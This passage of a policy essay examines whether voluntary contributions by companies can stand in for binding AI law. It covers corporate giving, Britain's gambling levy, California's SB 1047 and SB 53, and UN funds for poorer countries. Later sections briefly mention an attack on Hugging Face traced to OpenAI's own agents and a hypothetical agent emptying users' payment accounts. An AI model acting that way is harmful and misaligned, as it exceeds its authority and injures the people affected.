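- Their comments on that rule resembled each other more than other pairs of comments did, and the resemblance was closest just after a donation.
- When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's own comment, and more likely to cite the company.

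The study compares each pair of company and non-profit with itself at other times, so a lasting similarity between the two can't produce the result. This partly rules out the explanation that companies give to groups that work on the same subjects and agree with them anyway. However, a new subject might still unite the two and lead the company to make a grant. The evidence is therefore about timing, though it is much stronger than a mere coincidence of dates.

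Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings. In the harsher one, non-profits change their comments in return for grants. They mention an association of children's dentists that received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation and went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". In the milder reading, the non-profit writes what it would have written anyway, and the grant pays for the time. Even then the agency can be misled, because it hears more from groups that agree with the company and does not know why. Disclosing the grants would help, because officials could then allow for them.

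Most corporate charitable giving probably has no political motive. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3 per cent of it may be politically motivated. Even so, that share was 2.5 times what companies' political action committees gave each year.

AI safety grants may not have the same effect. The AI Safety Fund announces who receives its money, so a legislative aide can find out whether a witness has taken any. Direct gifts from a company or its executives are harder to trace, so *Hall of Mirrors* had to leave them out. The risk is greatest in a small field. If most of the people who understand a technical question have taken money from developers, a legislator may struggle to find a second opinion from someone who hasn't.

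### Lighter penalties for companies with a good name

Voluntary contributions might also make enforcement of a law more lenient after it has passed. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) studied 131 cases in which American companies faced sanctions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. Companies settle nearly all such cases by negotiating with prosecutors. The study compared the size of each settlement with the revenue from the bribes and with the company's score on about 60 indicators of social responsibility, including charitable giving.

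Companies that scored one point higher received sanctions about 30 per cent lower, an average reduction of $6.6 million. This might be because responsible companies commit milder offences, in ways the case files do not record. To address this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's headquarters state. Companies in states with longer codes, adjusted for population, tend to have higher scores, but a longer code in Ohio, for example, should not affect how a subsidiary in China pays bribes. This method gave an estimated reduction of 65 per cent, or $14.3 million, per point.

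If the assumption about legal codes holds, a better score reduces the sanction. That assumption is plausible but can't be proved, and the second estimate is more than twice the first. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to the scores being a noisy measure of reputation. They may be right, but the smaller estimate is safer to rely on. The score also covers staff relations, products and the environment, so these results don't show that a donation by itself leads to leniency.

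Prosecutors may be more lenient with a well-regarded company because they give it the benefit of the doubt or fear that a jury would. Both reasons could apply to AI. A California attorney general deciding whether to seek the full $1 million penalty might be more lenient with a developer that funds half the safety researchers in the state. California's maximum is so low that it leaves little room for leniency, while the higher European maximum leaves far more.

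### Britain's gambling levy

Britain relied on donations from gambling companies to pay for work on addiction for almost two decades before it made the payments compulsory. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers charge the companies a levy for this work, but ministers did not use the power during that time. Companies instead gave money for research, education and treatment, mostly to a charity now called GambleAware. Their licences required them to contribute something but set no amount, so how much they gave was voluntary.

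GambleAware asked each company for 0.1 per cent of its gross gambling yield, the stakes it keeps after paying out winnings. Some companies gave as little as £1 a year, according to the government. A large company that paid in full was therefore also making up for competitors that had met their licence condition with a token payment.

By 2019 opposition politicians were calling for a compulsory levy of 1 per cent. That summer five of the largest companies promised to raise their own contributions from 0.1 to 1 per cent by 2023. As Segerson and Miceli would have predicted, the offer grew with the threat. Ministers welcomed the promise and did not impose a levy at that point. The promise may have forestalled one, but the dates alone do not show what it changed, because ministers had not used their power in the previous 14 years either, when the companies were offering a tenth as much.

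More money did not resolve the other complaint, which was about independence. In 2022 NHS England, which runs England's health service, decided to stop taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics. Patients were uncomfortable with treatment that the industry had paid for, and clinicians saw a conflict of interest. GambleAware maintained that the industry had no say in its decisions. Even if that was true, it would probably not have reassured a patient who had lost his house to a betting company.

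The statutory levy began on 6 April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of their yield, depending on the kind of gambling, and most online operators pay the top rate. An online bookmaker with a yield of £500 million owes £5.5 million a year. Previously, GambleAware would have asked it for £500,000 and accepted less. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half of the money is for treatment, 30 per cent for prevention and 20 per cent for research, and public bodies decide how to spend it. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026.

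The donations paid for treatment that people might otherwise have gone without, and for clinics and helplines that the levy could later fund. In that sense, they were a long but temporary substitute for the law. They did not prevent it in the end, partly because their weaknesses (the £1 donors, the clinics' discomfort) became arguments for it. One industry in one country is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

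The levy changed who pays and who decides. It does not reward a bookmaker for treating customers better, since one that stops problem gamblers from betting pays the same rate as one that sends them free bets. That incentive has to come from other rules. An AI levy would have the same limitation, so a developer could not reasonably offer to pay one in exchange for exemption from audits.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

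AI companies made their first voluntary commitments to the White House about a year before Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 neared its final votes in August 2024. California is therefore the best place to check whether those commitments prevented a law from passing.

The bill's opponents mostly made other arguments. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of the state, and that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Meta and Google also opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other academics feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they might be held responsible for what others did with them. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

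Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to the bill's design, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that this might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not claim that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary. Those promises may have made the veto easier to accept, but that is a guess.

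He signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Kept, for large developers |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
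| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Kept, but normally within 15 days |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30% for later violations, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million in most cases, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

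SB 53 made compulsory the plans that leading developers were already publishing. It left out the strictest duty in the earlier bill, a release ban, which went beyond anything those developers had accepted. The law's text suggests that voluntary practice gave legislators a starting point, since they cited the voluntary frameworks as a reason to act and then added penalties and duties to employees that no company had offered. A sceptic could conclude instead that voluntary practice limited the law, because legislators took the part that companies no longer minded and left the rest, but the text supports this reading less well. Without the frameworks, California might have passed no law in 2025, or a stricter one, and there is no way to know which.

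In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI openly proposed letting voluntary commitments substitute for state requirements. It wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both are voluntary, so a company could have satisfied state law through a voluntary commitment to another government. The final Act accepts a federal standard for incident reports, but only if that standard is at least as strict as the Act's own.

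New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Hochul, the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, the ban was removed, and much of the text came to resemble SB 53. Illinois, by contrast, then added the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. If the promises of 2023 were meant to prevent state laws, they have worked poorly, though their record is more mixed if the aim was to keep those laws mild.

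### Political spending and the blocked Senate bill

Companies can also oppose a law directly, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of their voluntary contributions. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That sum is about ten times what donors first committed to the AI Safety Fund. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

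In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In the terms of the earlier table, Anthropic is spending to raise the chance of a law, while Leading the Future is spending to lower it. If Segerson and Miceli are right about what makes companies volunteer, Anthropic's gift may do more for voluntary safety at other companies than a research grant of the same size.

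Spending does not always get the industry the laws it wants. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with support from much of the industry. Six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

On 29 September 2026, the day that President Trump and the six companies signed their accord, opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate. It is tempting to connect the two. A senator who had just watched the companies promise outside auditors and board committees had an easy answer for anyone who demanded a law, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that officials are open to such reassurance. But the bill's opponents may have meant to stop it whatever happened at the White House. To show that the accord made the difference, one would need to find senators who had been ready to let the bill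 through and changed their minds because of it. The date cannot supply that. (SB 1047's veto and SB 53's signature also fell on 29 September, and nobody thinks that the calendar is to blame.)

### Companies that ask for binding rules

Some AI developers want to be regulated, so it is inaccurate to describe them as forestalling laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for binding rules. OpenAI also called for California to strengthen SB 53, two years after opposing SB 1047. The attack on Hugging Face in July, which happened between those two positions, may explain some of the change.

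A careful developer has good reasons to want a law, since a costly promise is hard to keep while competitors carry on, as Anthropic found with its pledge to pause. A careful developer's voluntary spending also makes it more likely to support a law, because complying will cost it less than it will cost its competitors. Models of how voluntary action forestalls laws mostly leave this out, since they treat all companies as equally opposed.

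Developers can ask for binding rules as a way to get weaker ones. A national law would spare them from following three state Acts, and if Congress also overrode those Acts, the new law could be stricter or more lenient than they were. A federal law that required only what the accord contains, with no penalties, would be binding in name only and would leave developers less constrained than they are now in Illinois. Readers can tell whether a company is seeking weaker rules by reading the bill it supports and checking whether it still supports the bill after amendments that cost it money.

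By December 2026 the American duties on frontier developers still came mainly from the states, and New York's Act was about to take effect.

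## Money from wealthy states in place of duties on developers

The duties in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union may make models safer everywhere, since developers usually sell the same model in many countries. But the authorities that receive the reports and impose the fines serve the public at home. A person in Malawi who loses money to an American company's AI agent has no claim under those laws, and her own government may be unable to reach the company. Wealthy states offer countries like hers help such as training for officials, computing time and development money. Can that help make up for duties that developers do not owe abroad?

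### Why a foreign developer is hard to reach

Suppose the agent empties the accounts of 3,000 users of a Malawian mobile-payment service, who lose $2 million in total. The developer has no office, staff or bank account in Malawi. If a Malawian court orders the company to pay, the victims still have to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, and that court can refuse if it thinks the Malawian court had no jurisdiction over the company. They could sue in California from the start, but the judge might decide that Malawi was the more convenient place for a trial. A fine from a Malawian regulator would be harder to enforce, because California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties.

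Many countries are in this position. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, write that some companies avoid having a legal presence in countries where they operate. The same AI system can then face close scrutiny in one country and almost none in another, and a company can choose where to face it. Some developers also have more lawyers and money than the governments they negotiate with.

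A government has power over a foreign company that wants to keep its customers in that country. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office, and restored it in October after the company named a legal representative and paid its fines. Nigeria's consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but a tribunal upheld the fine and Meta stayed. The European Union's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell there. Malawi could copy the rule, but a developer that earns very little in Malawi might prefer to leave.

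Foreign governments may also not hear about incidents. Under the American state laws, developers report to state offices and don't have to warn foreign governments, so Australia depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell it about the Medicare incident.

### A fund that nobody has to pay into

In July 2025 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the General Assembly proposals for helping poorer countries to build, use and govern AI. Member states had asked for them the year before in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. Nearly all the proposals, set out in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), are voluntary.

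| Option | How it would work | Who would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Governments and foundations pool their grants, with $1–3 billion to start | Nobody |
| Transaction contribution | Large technology platforms give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions | Nobody |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide money now, and donor states repay them over many years | Donor states that have signed a pledge |
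| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels a country's debt if the country spends an equivalent amount on AI | The debtor country, once it accepts |
| Help in kind | Companies supply computing credits, courses or other services | Nobody |

The bonds would come closest to a binding duty. Guterres models them on a vaccine scheme in which donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. A government can still refuse to sign, but once it has signed, it remains bound even if its ministers change.

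At the rates in the table, platforms would have to handle between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of eligible business for the transaction contribution to raise $1 billion. Guterres cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But much of that money came from taxes that governments imposed on passengers, whereas platforms could withdraw from the AI contribution at any time.

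Companies giving help in kind would supply services cheaply and gain new customers and skilled recruits in return. This could be a fair trade, and a university with no computers may be glad of it. But a ministry that runs its health records on one developer's free credits will find it harder to fine that developer.

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where most have no national AI strategy and very few experts, to tier 4, where companies build frontier models. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would spend two to four years helping a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, and some of them towards tier 2. It would pay for skills, computing, data, models and a strategy. Legislators and regulators would learn enough to write sensible laws.

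The fund would not compensate anyone for harm, and it would fall well short of creating a working system of accountability. In Guterres's scheme, countries develop laws on accountability and access to remedies on their way to tier 3. At tier 1, a country's regulations would still be "emerging, though are often fragmented". Tier 1 is a reasonable place to start, but it does not replace a court that can make a developer pay for harm.

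### What donors have pledged since

Guterres repeated the appeal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, this time with a target of $3 billion. He called this less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). Some companies do have annual revenue above $300 billion, as the comparison requires, but none of them has to contribute.

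By December 2026 no government, foundation or company appeared to have publicly pledged money to the proposed fund. A United Nations progress tracker lists the task of developing financing options as completed, because the Secretary-General submitted his proposals on time. The UN also has a smaller Digital Cooperation Fund, which helped prepare the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and is now raising money so that people from developing countries can attend. Commitments to that fund from 2023 to March 2026, for AI and all other subjects, totalled $8.6 million, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This is about 0.3 per cent of what Guterres wants for AI alone.

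An African summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but Guterres warned that several such announcements came without an identified source of money. He also counted 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that recent announcements might leave out, even if the fund reached all 54 African countries.

Philanthropists are interested too. In September 2026 more than 60 leaders, including Bill Gates, met at the UAE's mission to the UN to discuss AI in developing countries. A white paper launched there suggested that donors pay for independent evaluation and data in local languages, which commercial investors tend to neglect. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reported one agreement at the end of the meeting, in which two foundations agreed to "explore ways" of helping communities adopt AI.

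### What people asked for in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that over 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments, the only participants who could sign a treaty, were also the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

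The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, set out seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked states to establish the Global Fund and to make technology transfer mandatory. It also wanted developing countries to control how others mine their national data and to share the benefits, but none of the seven priorities would make a developer pay for harm.

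Campaigners from the same countries asked for much more. Two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy group, published in full. They wanted a moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and social scoring. They also called on states to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold companies accountable for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, and to adapt it to AI. Alongside these duties, they wanted money in the form of "global commitments to underwrite" AI infrastructure in the South and a public computing facility.

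The UN Human Rights Council voted in 2014 to start negotiating the treaty, by 20 to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU countries then on the council voted against. Twelve years later, states still had not adopted the treaty.

After the meeting, five civil society coalitions, including the two networks, set out their views again in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the Dialogue to lay the groundwork for binding accountability standards across the AI industry. The UN's scientific panel on AI had questioned whether existing liability law can hold transnational companies responsible, and the coalitions took up this doubt. They asked states to work together on tracing harm to particular design choices and on dividing responsibility among the companies involved, which may be more useful to the 3,000 people in Malawi than a new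 treaty.

The meeting could not have granted any of these requests. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* explains that states set up the Dialogue as a forum without negotiations, which ends in a summary by its co-chairs. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging convergence, none of which includes a sum of money or a duty for developers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the areas as AI's promise and its wider implications, the need to invest in countries that lack capacity, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation.

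States never empowered the Dialogue to make binding rules, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not making them. Some participants in a later discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. But binding rules face clear obstacles. The American delegate, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a related summit that week that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, states will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has so far authorised no session after that.

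### What small islands asked for and what they received

Poorer countries have spent three decades on a similar problem with climate change. It harms people who did little to cause it, and the countries most responsible would rather offer aid than accept liability. Negotiators call the harm that people cannot avoid or adapt to "loss and damage".

In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of an alliance of small island states, proposed an international insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. Industrialised countries would have had to fund it, with half of each country's share based on its national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 20 per cent of the group's income and 30 per cent of its emissions would have paid 25 per cent. The islands took the idea from a 1963 nuclear liability treaty, which belongs to the family of treaties that Tran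 uses as a model for AI compensation.

The industrialised countries did not accept the pool. The 1992 climate convention mentioned insurance only as something for its members to consider. In Warsaw in 2013, states created a body to study loss and damage and coordinate help, but it had no compensation to hand out.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave the islands part of what they wanted. Article 8 recognised loss and damage as a separate subject, which made it hard for later conferences to drop. In exchange, the United States and others insisted on paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the agreement, under which Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several Pacific states formally declared when they joined that they were not giving up their rights under other international law.

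States agreed to create a fund in 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, and settled its terms the next year. Contributions are voluntary, and the terms again exclude liability and compensation. By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in roughly half of it. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino have estimated that loss and damage in developing countries could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. Even at the lower figure, the pledges would cover less than 0.3 per cent of one year's loss and damage, and donors may never repeat them. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, gave up its seat on the fund's board in March 2025, and no other country could make it return.

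| | Insurance pool proposed in 1991 | Loss and damage fund agreed in 2022 | Proposed Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries | Donors that choose to | Donors that choose to |
| What sets the amount | National income and emissions | The donor | The donor |
| What the money is for | Insured losses from rising seas | Relief and recovery from climate damage | Skills, computing, data and national strategies |
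| Position on liability | Countries pay by formula, without proof of fault | Terms exclude it | Leaves existing claims alone |

The islands did gain from the fund. It can pay to rebuild homes or move a village without a lawsuit, and in April 2025 its board set aside $250 million for a first round of grants. If the islands had held out for the 1991 pool, they might have received nothing.

They also gave up less than paragraph 51 seems to imply. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for. The judges unanimously found that both general international law and the climate treaties require states to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies with due care. A state that breaches these duties may owe full reparation, including compensation, if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and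 certain link between the breach and its loss. The climate treaties do not displace these rules. The opinion is not binding and awards no money, but it gives the islands a legal argument that they had not lost through a decade of voluntary finance.

Governments are already writing terms for AI that resemble those in climate agreements. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, prepared for COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, recognises that developing countries need finance and computing capacity, and states that its objectives "create no new obligations".

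### Where AI differs from carbon dioxide

Nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his home. He asked it to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood defences, which was RWE's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. If he had won, he would still have needed other funding for the rest. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable to someone abroad, but rejected his claim because the danger to his house was too small.

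Harm from AI often has far fewer possible culprits. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. AI production is also concentrated. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN scientific panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues.

A closer precedent for this kind of harm is an older dispute over a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. The source of the fumes was known. The two governments agreed to arbitration, Canada paid compensation, and in 1941 the tribunal also ordered binding limits on the smelter's emissions, with instruments to monitor them. The arbitrators had jurisdiction only because Canada had consented, and few small countries today could press the United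 States or China as the United States pressed Canada.

The smelter comparison is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to one developer. A pooled fund is more appropriate in those cases, much as it is for climate damage.

However, a government fund is harder to defend for traceable AI harm than for climate damage. Nearly everyone in a rich country has benefited from burning fuel, so it makes some sense for taxpayers to pay for the damage. But a handful of AI companies make the decisions about frontier models, and public money would spare them the cost of bad decisions. In the earlier example, the firm that expected to pay for none of its harm would still spend nothing on precautions if a wealthy government trained fifty regulators in a country that could not enforce its rules against the firm.

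### Sooner than a treaty

The best argument for the money is that it could arrive while diplomats are still negotiating. A donor can pay for a regulator's training this year, whereas negotiators have worked on the treaty on corporate abuses for more than a decade without agreeing on a final text. A treaty would also do little for a country without staff who can read a developer's incident report, decide whether it is plausible and know what to ask next. Nigeria could fine Meta because it already had a regulator able to investigate the company and defend its findings before a tribunal.

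Training officials can also lead to binding duties, through purchasing contracts. Guterres describes a German programme that teaches officials, among other things, to write purchasing rules for AI. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system can require the seller, in the contract, to report failures within three days, pay for injuries and accept arbitration. Officials who have never seen such clauses will not think to ask for them. More than 170 countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a ministry can enforce an award against a foreign company even where it could not collect a fine. These duties cover only what the government buys, and the seller can refuse the terms.

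Capacity also takes time to build, which is a reason to start early without giving up on common rules. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker at the Geneva meeting wanted countries to introduce compatible systems for testing and incident reporting in stages, as their institutions allowed. Before the meeting, an Indian research centre and an international alliance of companies and rights groups had also suggested shared frameworks for incident reporting (CCG and GNI, 2026).

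But a country cannot plan on voluntary help. If a donor pays for 20 inspectors and stops after two years, the country has to find their salaries or let them go, and it has nobody to sue. The climate fund shows how far pledges can fall short of need even when the harm is well documented and the donors accept that they should help. Countries may also hesitate to criticise a donor's companies while they wait for the next payment, though nobody has shown that this has happened with AI.

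The more basic objection is that training regulators does not give them jurisdiction over foreign developers. Even if Malawi trained the best AI regulators in Africa, they could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or collect a fine from a company with no assets in Malawi. Only the governments where the developers operate can easily change that, and they would not need the agreement of 193 states. California could require developers to warn an affected foreign government when they report an incident to Cal OES. The United States could make it easier for foreign victims to sue in its courts or to enforce judgments won at home. These changes would cost taxpayers far less than $3 billion but would cost developers more, which may be why wealthy states find it easier to talk about the fund.

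Poorer countries can take the money and keep asking for duties on developers, because Guterres's proposal would not require recipients to waive any claims. The climate talks suggest checking two things in the terms. The first is whether they include a sentence like paragraph 51, which a country should not accept merely to get a subject onto the agenda. The second is whether donors have signed binding commitments, as they did for vaccines.
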